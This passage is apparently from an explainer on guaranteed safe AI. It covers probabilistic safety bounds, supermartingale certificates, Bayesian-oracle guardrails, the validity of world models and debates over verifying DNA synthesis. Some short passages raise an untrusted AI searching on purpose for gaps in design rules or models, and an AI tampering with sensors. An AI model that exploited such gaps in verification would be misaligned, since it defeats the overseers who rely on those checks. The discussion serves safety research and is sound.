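The limits often come from data, which makes them uncertain too. If a component passes 3,000 independent tests without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that its chance of failing a test is below 0.001. Even if a proof that uses this limit has no errors, the limit itself is known with only 95% confidence.

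### Fixed and changing probabilities

An interval for a probability can mean that the probability has one fixed but unknown value, or that it may change from step to step within the interval. Suppose a boiler bursts only if an unreliable valve opens at the first signal and then stays shut at the second. The valve opens with probability $p$, between 0.4 and 0.6.

If $p$ is fixed, the chance of a burst is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, at $p = 0.5$. If $p$ can change between signals, the worst case is $p = 0.6$ at the first signal and $p = 0.4$ at the second, and the chance of a burst is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.36$.

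Garud Iyengar defined the two readings in 2005 as the static and dynamic models, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes his definitions. The choice between them often makes no difference. For the component that fails with probability 0.001 to 0.002, the worst case is 0.002 at every step, so letting the probability change between steps does not make the worst case any worse. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the two readings agree for a large class of models. The main conditions, as Suilen and colleagues state them, are that the limits for each state and action are independent of the limits for the others, and that both the controller and the environment choose based on the current state alone. The worst choice in a given state is then the same on every visit.

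The boiler breaks these conditions because the first and second signals are different states that share the same $p$. A controller with memory can also break them. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), a controller reaches the same state by two routes and then acts differently depending on the route. If $p$ is the same on both routes, the expected score is 0.5 for any value of $p$, because a loss on one route cancels a gain on the other. If $p$ can differ between routes and lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst expected score is 0.45.

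The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is most naturally read as allowing the probability to change from one step to the next, since it doesn't link the distributions chosen from the world model's set at different steps. This is the safe reading, because a bound that holds however the probability changes also holds if it stays fixed.

It can also be much too cautious. If the boiler bursts only after the valve opens and then sticks, ten times in a row, the worst-case probability is about one in a million if $p$ is fixed and one in 27,000 if $p$ can change. An acceptable controller might fail verification for this reason alone.

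A modeller who is sure that $p$ is fixed can avoid this by making it a hidden part of the state that never changes, which the definition permits because it allows any set of states. If $p$ has only a few possible values, the verifier can check a given controller against each of them separately. Designing the best controller is harder, because it may need memory to learn about $p$ from what it observes. When many steps share uncertain quantities that range over intervals, even evaluating a given controller is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The lower figure also depends on $p$ staying fixed, which would not be true of a valve that wears out over the years.

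What the environment knows also matters, as it did in the coin-guessing game. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction that shares its title with the survey by Suilen and colleagues, classifies models by what an adversary can observe before setting the probabilities. In one version, the adversary sees the current state but not the controller's next action. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which the controller can expect a reward of 75 if the environment doesn't see the controller's action first, and only 55 if it does. In the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the action is an input to the world model, so the environment can respond to it, which is again the cautious choice.

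### Supermartingale certificates

Working backwards is straightforward when there are finitely many states. For a system with continuous states, an engineer can look for a certificate instead. It is a function $V$ that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

$$V(x) \geq 0 \ \text{ for every state } x$$
$$V(x) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every unsafe state } x$$
$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \leq V(x) \ \text{ for every safe state } x$$

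The last condition means that $V$ does not rise on average from one step to the next, which makes it a supermartingale. If all three conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most $V(x_0)$, the value of $V$ at the start.

To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of $V$ over all possible runs never rises above $V(x_0)$. $V$ is at least 1 for runs that have become unsafe and at least 0 for the others. So if a share $q$ of the runs has become unsafe, the average is at least $q$, and therefore $q$ is at most $V(x_0)$.

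A dam gives a simple example. Each week, the water behind it rises by 10 centimetres with probability 1/3 and falls by 10 centimetres with probability 2/3. Let $x$ be the level above normal in steps of 10 centimetres, and suppose the water spills over at $x = 20$. A suitable certificate is

$$V(x) = 2^{x-20}$$

A wet week doubles $V$ and a dry week halves it, so its average after a week is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2V + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2}V = V$. If a storm has left the water at $x = 5$, the chance that it spills over before returning to normal is at most $2^{-15}$, or one in 32,768. The exact chance is about one in 33,825, so the bound is about 3% too high.

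The same certificate works when the chance of a wet week is uncertain. $V$ falls on average whenever that chance is below 1/3, so the bound holds even if the chance changes every week, as long as it never exceeds 1/3. In general, $V$ must not rise on average under any distribution in the credal set.

Many systems have no certificate that works for unlimited time. Suppose the water can't fall below its normal level, so a dry week at $x = 0$ leaves it unchanged. Then $V$ rises on average at $x = 0$. Given unlimited time, the dam is certain to spill over, because there will eventually be 20 wet weeks in a row.

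A weaker condition still gives a bound for a limited time. If $V$ rises on average by at most $c$ per step, then the probability of becoming unsafe within $T$ steps is at most

$$V(x_0) + cT$$

Adding $c$ to $V$ for every remaining step gives a quantity that does not rise on average, because each step removes one $c$, which cancels the permitted rise. By the earlier result, the probability of harm is therefore at most this quantity's starting value, $V(x_0) + cT$. For example, if $V$ starts at 0.001 and can rise by $10^{-6}$ per step, the probability of harm over 1,000 steps is at most $0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002$. Over a million steps, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

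For the dam, $c$ is a third of $2^{-20}$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Starting from the normal level, the chance of a spill within 1,000 weeks is at most about 0.0003.

The certificate can also depend on the time left. The pump's table is such a certificate, because its value for each state and number of days left is the exact chance of a breakdown, and these values don't rise on average as the days pass. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to continuous states and shows how to search for the certificate that gives the best bound over a limited or unlimited horizon.

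### Learned certificates

Finding $V$ for a complicated system is hard, so researchers train neural networks to do it, as they do for certificates without probabilities. Ammann, in the 2026 successor to Dalrymple's thesis, lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates that the Safeguarded AI programme should support. These prove that a system probably reaches a goal without first becoming unsafe. They usually scale $V$ differently, so that it is at most 1 at the start and at least some large number $\lambda$ in the unsafe region. The chance of failure is then at most $1/\lambda$. Outside the goal, $V$ must fall on average, so that the system can't wander forever.

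Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, tested this on a simulated agent that has to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms, with random noise in every movement. With a single neural controller for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit the walls, and they could not verify the controller. They then split the journey into shorter moves and trained a controller and a certificate for each. The guaranteed chance of success was 75.1% for moving from the starting room to one of its neighbours and 72.3% for moving to the other. Guarantees for successive moves multiply, so two moves with guarantees of 72.3% and 72.2% have a combined guarantee of only 52%.

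Žikelić and colleagues also proved a better bound from the same certificates. If there is a limit to how much $V$ can rise in one step, the system takes at least some number $N$ of steps to reach danger. If $V$ also falls on average to a fraction $\gamma$ of its value at every step, the chance of failure is at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 100$ and values typical of their experiment, the guaranteed chance of success rises from 99% to 99.87%.

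Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, work in continuous time. Like Kranzlmüller and colleagues, they train the network until an upper bound on its violations of the conditions reaches zero. They calculate this bound separately for each small cell of the state space and split the worst cells during training.

Kong and colleagues set a target of 95%, which means $V$ must be at least 20 in the unsafe region. Their hardest test was a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly forwards. The model has three variables and includes random disturbances. They trained a controller together with a certificate that the modelled aircraft moves safely from near-hover to forward flight with a probability of at least 95%. This took almost 23 hours on a desktop processor and used 167,411 cells. In simulations, the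 controller succeeded every time.

A 5% chance of failure would be unacceptable for a real aircraft. The true chance may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that. The method also slows down sharply as variables are added. For a standard family of random processes, the average time to verify a system was 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and almost 32 hours with five. The earlier method used for comparison ran out of memory with three variables.

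Kong and colleagues offer a faster method for larger systems, which checks the conditions at a million random states instead of in every cell. For ten variables, it took about a minute and a half and gave a success rate above 99.99%. The conditions can still fail at some states. With near-certain confidence, these make up at most about 0.013% of all states, weighted by how likely the sampling was to pick them. The 99.99% figure follows only if the conditions hold at every state, so it is good evidence but not a proved bound. Random sampling also tends to miss failures that occur only in rare states.

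### Weighing many theories of the world

All these bounds assume that the world model is already settled. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what can be guaranteed when there are many candidate theories and nobody knows which one is right. The average of the theories' risk estimates can be much too low if few of the other theories agree with the correct one. The highest estimate is never too low as long as one of the candidates is correct, but it may come from a theory that fits the evidence badly.

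Bengio and colleagues therefore weigh the theories by Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After some observations, its new probability, called the posterior, is proportional to its prior times the probability of those observations under that theory.

The probability of harm is easier to bound when the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. The bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Once there is enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so it can't be used to tell when the bound has begun to hold.

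An AI system that acts in the world doesn't receive independent samples, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues let each theory assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so a theory can describe a world that changes. The posterior of the true theory may no longer approach 1, but with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The proof again uses the supermartingale argument, which applies because 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory does not rise on average.

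The bound follows in three steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior.
2. Keep each theory that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the result is an upper bound on the true probability of harm at every time and for every action.

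Suppose a controller is considering whether to fire up a boiler, and there are three theories of the boiler that started out equally likely:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| The boiler is sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| The boiler has some rust | 9.99% | 1% |
| The boiler has a deep crack | 0.01% | 50% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.2%. With $\delta$ at one in 1,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.0003 is small enough. The crack theory has a share of only 0.0001, so it is excluded and the bound is 1%. With $\delta$ at one in 10,000, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00003, so the crack theory is included and the bound rises to 50%. Requiring a more reliable guarantee can therefore rule out an action that is almost certainly fine.

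The bound also applies to only one decision at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. A guardrail for a system that acts often would need a very low threshold for each action.

One experiment tested the idea on a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and earns a random reward, but the game "explodes" and kills the agent if a reward is too high. Each game lasts at most 25 rounds, and there are 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with $\alpha$ close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the agent died often. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average prediction.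 In this game, at least, the values of $\alpha$ that give a strong guarantee were too strict to be useful.

The result depends on assumptions that would be difficult to meet outside a game. The true theory must be one of the candidates and have a prior probability above zero. If it isn't among them, independent data will still favour the theories that predict the observations best, but those could be badly wrong about a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. Using the result also requires calculating the posteriors, finding the most cautious remaining theory at every decision and defining harm. Bengio and colleagues list these as open problems, along with the risk that a simple but overcautious theory is never ruled out.

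Keeping several theories can guard against tampering. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the recording system fails. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both will probably remain in the set until then. If the first theory counts interference with the sensors as harm, a cautious AI system would avoid interfering with them even once.

### From a formula to a trained predictor

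*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a design built around Bayesian reasoning and meant to explain the world rather than pursue goals. It favours simple theories that fit the data, and considers several at once to avoid overconfidence.

In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and training might make it systematically underestimate harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this danger. In its design, the network assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. The training data present most texts as evidence that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer.

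Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. Dangerous networks must be rare among those that training could start from. They find this plausible because a network would have to make coordinated errors across many questions to cause the kind of harm they have in mind. Training must also not make dangerous networks much more common, so the design never rewards a network for what happens after people use its predictions. They admit that this requirement is hard to test by looking at a network's answers, and they haven't yet built the system that would label the training data.

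The guardrail in the 2026 design relies on the network's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. For the boiler, that average is 0.2%, whereas the 2024 method would give 1% or 50%. The 2026 design therefore lacks the earlier method's protection in cases where little of the data supports the correct theory.

The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its guarantee is also relative to the posterior, not the real world. If nothing in the data suggests that a boiler might be cracked, even a perfectly trained network will predict a low risk, and the guardrail will let the controller light the boiler.

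## Can a world model be accurate enough to support a guarantee?

A safety proof applies to a real boiler or car only if the machine behaves as the world model allows, so somebody has to compare the model with the machine.

### A correct proof on a wet road

In the proof about stopping before an obstacle, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate for half a second when it is 54.35 metres from the obstacle, provided its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared.

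Suppose it has rained, and the wet road lets the car brake at only 3 metres per second squared. The controller still assumes 5, so at 54.35 metres it accelerates. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21 metres a second with 44.1 metres left, and it brakes as hard as it can. From that speed it needs $21^2/(2 \times 3) = 73.5$ metres, so it hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{21^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 44.1} \approx 13.3$$

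metres a second, or about 48 kilometres an hour. It should have had 83.75 metres at the start.

The proof correctly shows that the car stops if the brakes deliver 5, but they don't deliver 5 on this road. Running the prover again would give the same result because the formulas don't include rain.

A more cautious assumption helps only if it is cautious enough:

| Least braking the proof assumes (m/s²) | Distance at which the car may accelerate | Result on the wet road |
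|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.35 m | Hits the obstacle at 13.3 m/s |
| 4 | 65.4 m | Hits the obstacle at 10.5 m/s |
| 3 | 83.75 m | Stops just in time |
| 1 | 230.75 m | Stops with 147 m to spare |

Assuming a braking rate of 1 would cover many icy roads too, but the car would then need 231 metres of clear road before it was allowed to speed up, which would make it of little use in a city. Finding a bound that is true and still tight enough to be useful takes knowledge of tyres and roads.

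### Models written by engineers

An engineer who models the car by hand takes the equations from physics and the constants from measurements. Mechanics gives the stopping distance for any constant braking rate, but the rate itself depends on the tyres, the road surface and the water on it, so the engineer measures it on a test track. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more in all of 100 stops on dry tarmac, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such stops would fall below that rate, but the test provides no information about wet tarmac.

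Deriving the whole model from physics would remove some of this measuring. Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on provably safe systems, describes engineering as a stack of models in which each layer justifies the one above. In a computer chip, the physics of electrons in silicon justifies a model of transistors and wires, which in turn justifies a model of ones and zeros. Omohundro also gives an example of this failing, the Rowhammer attack, in which a program accesses the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. This can't happen in the model of ones and zeros, so a proof in that model can't rule it out.

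Engineers can also compare a simple model with a detailed simulator. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, express the difference as a function $\gamma$ of the state $x$ and the command $u$:

$$|\,\mathbb{E}_w\,\hat f(x,u,w) - f(x,u)\,| \leq \gamma(x,u)$$

Here $f$ is the next state according to the equations, $\hat f$ is the next state in the simulator, and $w$ is the simulator's random noise. The function $\gamma$ limits how far the simulator's average next state can be from the one the equations predict. A designer can then treat the gap as a disturbance, like the draughts in the heated room, and look for a controller that works despite it. To find $\gamma$, Sangeerth and colleagues run both models at many sample states and add a margin for the states in between.

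Ignoring the noise can be dangerous. Earlier work assumed the simulator was deterministic when measuring the gap. Sangeerth and colleagues took a controller designed under that assumption for a small wheeled robot and ran it 1,000 times from the same start in a simulator with noise. The robot collided with obstacles in 44 of the runs.

Accounting for the noise takes a lot of data. Suppose it shifts the robot by about a centimetre at each step, and the designer wants to know the average to within a millimetre with 99% confidence. The inequality that Sangeerth and colleagues use would require 10,000 simulated steps for every combination of sample state and command.

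All this work compares a model with a simulator, which the paper assumes is close to reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes a simulator's fidelity, meaning how accurately it represents selected properties, from its realism, meaning how much it resembles the real world overall. A proof about braking needs high fidelity for tyres and roads, but it doesn't need convincing trees. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), however, ordinary simulation misses rare physical events, the dynamics of actuators such as brakes, and people's responses. *SimVerity* (2026) asks how often a system that passes in simulation then fails in deployment, which is more useful to know than whether the simulator looks right.

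### Models learned from data

Nobody can write equations for everything a car's camera might see, so developers also train world models on recordings. Such a model takes recent video and a driving command and generates video of what might happen next. Developers can then run their driving software in the generated world and count the crashes.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that this reverses the usual arrangement. Developers normally use a trusted simulator to test untrusted software, but here nobody has verified the simulator either. The paper proposes five levels of evidence:

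| Level | What developers must show | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks right | Nothing about safety |
| L1 | Different commands lead to different outcomes | The world responds to the driver, though perhaps wrongly |
| L2 | Responses match reality under stated conditions and for a stated time, and the model refuses other cases | Test results are valid within those limits |
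| L3 | Developers can tell the simulator's failures from the driving software's | Failures at the limits don't go unnoticed |
| L4 | Simulated and real results correlate within the limits | Good results in simulation predict good results on the road |

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that generated better-looking video was worse at following commands. They also note that no general method yet exists for reliably recognising the cases a model should refuse at L2.

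Another problem is that the recordings show what happened when people chose the actions. People slow down in the rain, so few recordings will show cars braking hard from high speed on a wet road. Driving software under test might do that, and the model would have little to base its prediction on. Zou makes the related point that knowing what usually accompanies poor visibility is different from knowing what would happen if visibility got worse. A model trained on recordings of careful drivers could predict that wet roads are hardly more dangerous than dry ones, because most of its data on wet roads comes from cars moving slowly.

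Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, describe how such an error can go unnoticed. If a learned model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if developers test it in the same model. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* builds on their analysis and ties validation to the intended use. Before deployment, somebody should be able to say what the model has to represent for that use, where it stops being reliable, and whether anyone has independently tested how well its results transfer to the real world.

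Even the evidence at L4 is too weak for a proof. A sound world model has to include rare skids among the possible outcomes, but simulated results can correlate closely with real ones even if the simulator never produces a skid. For now, learned models seem better suited to finding failures than to ruling them out.

### Models that language models write as code

A language model can also write a world model as an ordinary program. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, the advantage is that people can inspect the program, replay it and verify it separately from the language model that wrote it.

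In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn plain-language rules into code. They accept the program if it has the right form and satisfies a list of declared invariants in trial runs. A second language model can also review it. In three small simulated worlds, including a queue of patients, the programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly from the same rules made a mistake in every run, with the first coming after an average of 1 to 11 steps, depending on the world.

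A program contains a fixed set of mistakes, which somebody can look for, while a step-by-step predictor can make a new one at any time. But "verified" here means only that the program respects the declared invariants and passes the trial runs. With a weaker language model, the checks accepted every program even though none was right in all its branches. The researchers had also written the correct rules themselves and given them to the language model, which nobody can do for a real road. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the remaining error into the specification and perception. The declared rules may differ from the real ones, or the system may misread the state it is in.

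*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a program can pass every test but lack the rule that matters most. One experiment used a small chess variant with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 turns. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A language model wrote a program from the rules without the extra one, and the program had to predict every move correctly in a sample of about 40 random games.

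If a rule comes up in a share $r$ of games, a sample of $N$ games misses it with probability $(1-r)^N$, which is about 36% for these numbers. In a test with 20 attempts, nine programs passed, and the rule had never come up in their samples. A player that planned its moves with one of these programs scored 34.5% against an opponent that knew all the rules, where an even match would give about 50%. Showing the language model more games didn't help, because it was good at translating written rules into code but failed to infer the missing one.

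Some other checks were more effective. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions, which proved the program correct for every legal move. In a specially constructed game, a faulty program made no errors in 8,156 checks and then lost every time. Replacing one of the test's 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

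A good controller doesn't visit states at random, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time in random tests may be wrong much more often once a controller relies on it. For example, if the model wrongly permits high speed in some situation, a controller that tries to arrive early will make use of that situation whenever it can.

### How model errors add up

Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, given that it has held so far. The probability that it holds for two steps is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and for $n$ steps it is at least

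$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the proof establishes that nothing in the model ever causes harm, the real system stays safe for $n$ steps with at least this probability. If the proof allows harm with probability $p$, the real probability of harm is at most $p + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. With one step a second, the model's chance of holding throughout falls like this:

| $\varepsilon$ per second | After an hour | After a day | After a year |
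|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 99.6% | 92% | Practically nothing |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99.996% | 99.9% | 73% |
| $3.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 99.9999% | 99.997% | 99% |

If a model is wrong once in a million seconds, or about every 12 days, a guarantee based on it gives little assurance after a few weeks. The real system may cause harm less often than the model is wrong, since an unmodeled wet road does no harm if there is nothing to hit. But a proof can't rely on that unless the model includes wet roads.

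Nora Ammann argues that even guarantees for short periods would be useful, because a system could shut down at the end of each period unless somebody verifies it for the next. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the guarantee for ten minutes keeps 99.94% of its strength, but over the 144 such periods in a day the figure falls back to 92%. Shorter periods help only if a check between them, such as a runtime monitor, detects when the model no longer fits the environment.

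Small errors don't always accumulate in this way. The heated room stays between 15 and 25 degrees as long as the disturbance is at most half a degree an hour. Suppose the model also gets each hour's temperature wrong by up to 0.1 degrees. If the engineer adds this error to the disturbance, the proof gives limits of 14 and 26 degrees, which hold indefinitely. The room loses a tenth of any deviation every hour, so the errors add up to at most one degree. An engineer who knows the size of a model's errors can often allow for them in this way, and $\varepsilon$ then has to cover only the hours in which an error is larger than expected. In a system that pushes nearby states apart, though, the same 0.1-degree error would grow until the bound was useless.

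### Establishing a very small error rate

Keeping 99% of a guarantee for a year requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $3.2 \times 10^{-10}$. One way to support such a figure is to compare the model with reality many times and find no disagreement. After $N$ independent checks without an error, a tester can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the error rate is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Aguilar Martín uses this bound for programs that pass their tests. For 95% confidence in an error rate of $3.2 \times 10^{-10}$, the bound requires 9.4 billion checks, or almost 300 years of driving at one check a second. A fleet of 1,000 cars could collect that many in under four months, so the number of checks alone doesn't make this impractical. A single disagreement would raise the requirement to almost 15 billion checks.

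The bigger problem is that the bound assumes the checks are independent and made under the conditions the cars will later meet. Checks made in consecutive seconds on a dry motorway are nearly identical, and four months of driving that begin in May include no winter conditions. The cars also have to detect when the model is wrong, and they can't measure how well they would have braked on a wet road if they never had to brake on one.

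*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around $10^{-8}$ failures per hour and argues that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. That is over 100 times stricter than the rate that gives a 99% chance of a year without failure. Showing that a system meets it by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years.

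Engineers can reach low failure probabilities with fewer checks by combining independent safeguards. If harm requires two safeguards to fail in the same second, and each fails with probability $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, the combined probability is about $3.2 \times 10^{-10}$. Each safeguard then needs only about 170,000 checks. But the failures may not be independent, since the same film of oil on the road could cause two different grip sensors to give wrong readings.

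An engineer can also choose a bound that physics makes very hard to break. For example, if a limit on a pump follows from the power of its motor, engineers don't need nine billion tests to trust it. Much of the disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is over how many systems have such bounds.

### Dickson, Ammann and Omohundro

Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the two critiques that Ammann considers the most substantive, first objects that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the Perseverance rover's Mars landing, for example, but this guaranteed only that software bugs would not cause a failure. It didn't guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software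 would leave about 80% of the risk.

Dickson also argues that the most important threats are too complex to model, since they involve human bodies, minds and societies. And even a perfect model would need data about the present state of the world that nobody can collect. A team at Google spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that we will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

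Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model but replies that a bound can be true without being exact. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but substituting three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann says this simplification has no certified error bound, so the robot's success is evidence that a crude model can work well but is not enough for a guarantee.

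The reply is stronger on measuring the present state. Exact knowledge is necessary only for exact predictions, and a controller that knows its distance from an obstacle to within half a metre can keep half a metre further away. But a safety margin works only where small measurement errors stay small, because no reasonable margin is enough if they grow exponentially.

Omohundro's main reply is that we know the relevant physics, based on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that established theory covers everything in ordinary human experience, with exceptions only at extreme energies or near objects like black holes. Several commenters objected that knowing the equations doesn't mean we can calculate with them. Nobody uses the equations for electrons and quarks to predict how a tyre grips a wet road. Engineers use different approximations for different problems and take measurements to find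 out which ones work.

A proof can sometimes limit what a system will do without calculating its behavior step by step. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, which follows $m\,d^2x/dt^2 = -kx$. In this model the total energy $E$ never changes, which proves in one line that the weight can never move further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from its resting point. When a commenter doubted that such shortcuts exist for complex minds, Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail but thought it possible to prove that they stay within set limits.

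Omohundro also argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This is a good answer for anything people build. It can even apply to the surroundings, since a fence around a warehouse robot keeps people out, so the model doesn't have to cover them. But it doesn't help with things people can't redesign, such as the weather or the human immune system.

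Bridges illustrate both sides of the argument. Omohundro points out that there are about five million of them, that many have stood for centuries, and that engineers clearly don't build them on rough approximations that hold for short periods. But in 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, causing a collapse that killed six people. The calculations for the bridge's ordinary loads could all have been correct. Omohundro sees the accident as a reason to put more of the world into the model, but it also shows that a model can leave out something relevant.

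Another commenter argued that design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make the bridge fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses. A model accurate enough for honest engineers may therefore not be accurate enough to check an untrusted AI's work. The problem is the same as with the missing chess rule, except that the designer would be searching for the gap on purpose. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and argued that this makes stronger proofs necessary.

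Dickson expected AI to speed up proofs but not to help much with models until it was too late. AI can now write simple models very cheaply. Aguilar Martín's experiments spent about two dollars in total on language models. But somebody still had to know the rules of the game, and the missing rule was never added. Writing code more cheaply does little to shorten the years of driving or the laboratory work needed to show whether a model is right.

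### Has the problem only been moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

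A proof replaces the question of whether a system is safe with the question of whether its model is accurate, which can be easier to answer. For example, nobody can test the claim "this car will never hit a stationary obstacle" on every possible journey, but a test engineer knows how to investigate the claim "these brakes always deliver at least 3 metres per second squared of deceleration on the roads where the car drives". The proof makes the first claim depend on the second. It doesn't help if checking the model is as hard as checking safety directly.

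### The dispute over DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis machines are a good test case because all four of these people have argued about them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that these machines come with a proof that they can't produce dangerous pathogens.

Dickson understands this as a demand to predict whether any given DNA sequence could harm people. For a new virus, that would mean simulating the virus and a human body together over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the *Formal Verification is Overrated* talk, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

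Ammann replies by proposing a much smaller model. A virus that can't enter human cells can't infect anyone, so it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. The model then has to cover only a tiny patch of cell membrane. For a virus with 10 proteins and a list of 3,000 human surface proteins, that means 30,000 pairs. The method would also reject some harmless sequences, including helpful gene therapies. Ammann would therefore prepare antibodies against potentially dangerous proteins and refuse to make a sequence only if there is no antibody for it. Ammann accepts that this is beyond current capabilities.

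This improves on simulating a body, but the smaller model still has to be sound. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a check that considers only pairs of proteins could miss how they get in. DNA can also do harm without entering a human cell as a virus, for instance by coding for a toxin or a crop disease. The individual predictions would also have to be extremely reliable. If each of the 30,000 checks has a one in a million chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous pair, the chance of at least one such mistake is up to 3%.

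In Omohundro's own proposal, the machine would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a recognised authority, and it would delete its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The model has to cover the machine's electronics and the ways of attacking them, but not biology.

| Claim to be proved | What the model must cover | What the proof leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| This sequence will not harm anyone | Human bodies, other species and every later use | Nothing, but nobody has such a model |
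| This virus cannot enter human cells | Molecules on the virus and on the cell surface | Toxins, crop diseases and other kinds of harm |
| This machine makes only signed sequences | Electronics and tampering | Deciding which sequences are safe to sign |

A proof about signatures looks far more achievable than the others, though an attack like Rowhammer shows that even a model of electronics can omit something important. Dickson adds that a buyer would have trouble confirming that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, and accepts that it needs trustworthy hardware. The claim itself also has a loophole, because someone could order several signed fragments and join them.

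Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right that nobody can prove an arbitrary sequence harmless. Omohundro is also right that a weaker guarantee would be valuable, because machines without any such controls cost a few thousand dollars and the complete sequence of the smallpox virus is public. But with signatures, a committee of people still judges what is dangerous, and the proof only ensures that the machine follows their decision.

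### Domains that proponents exclude

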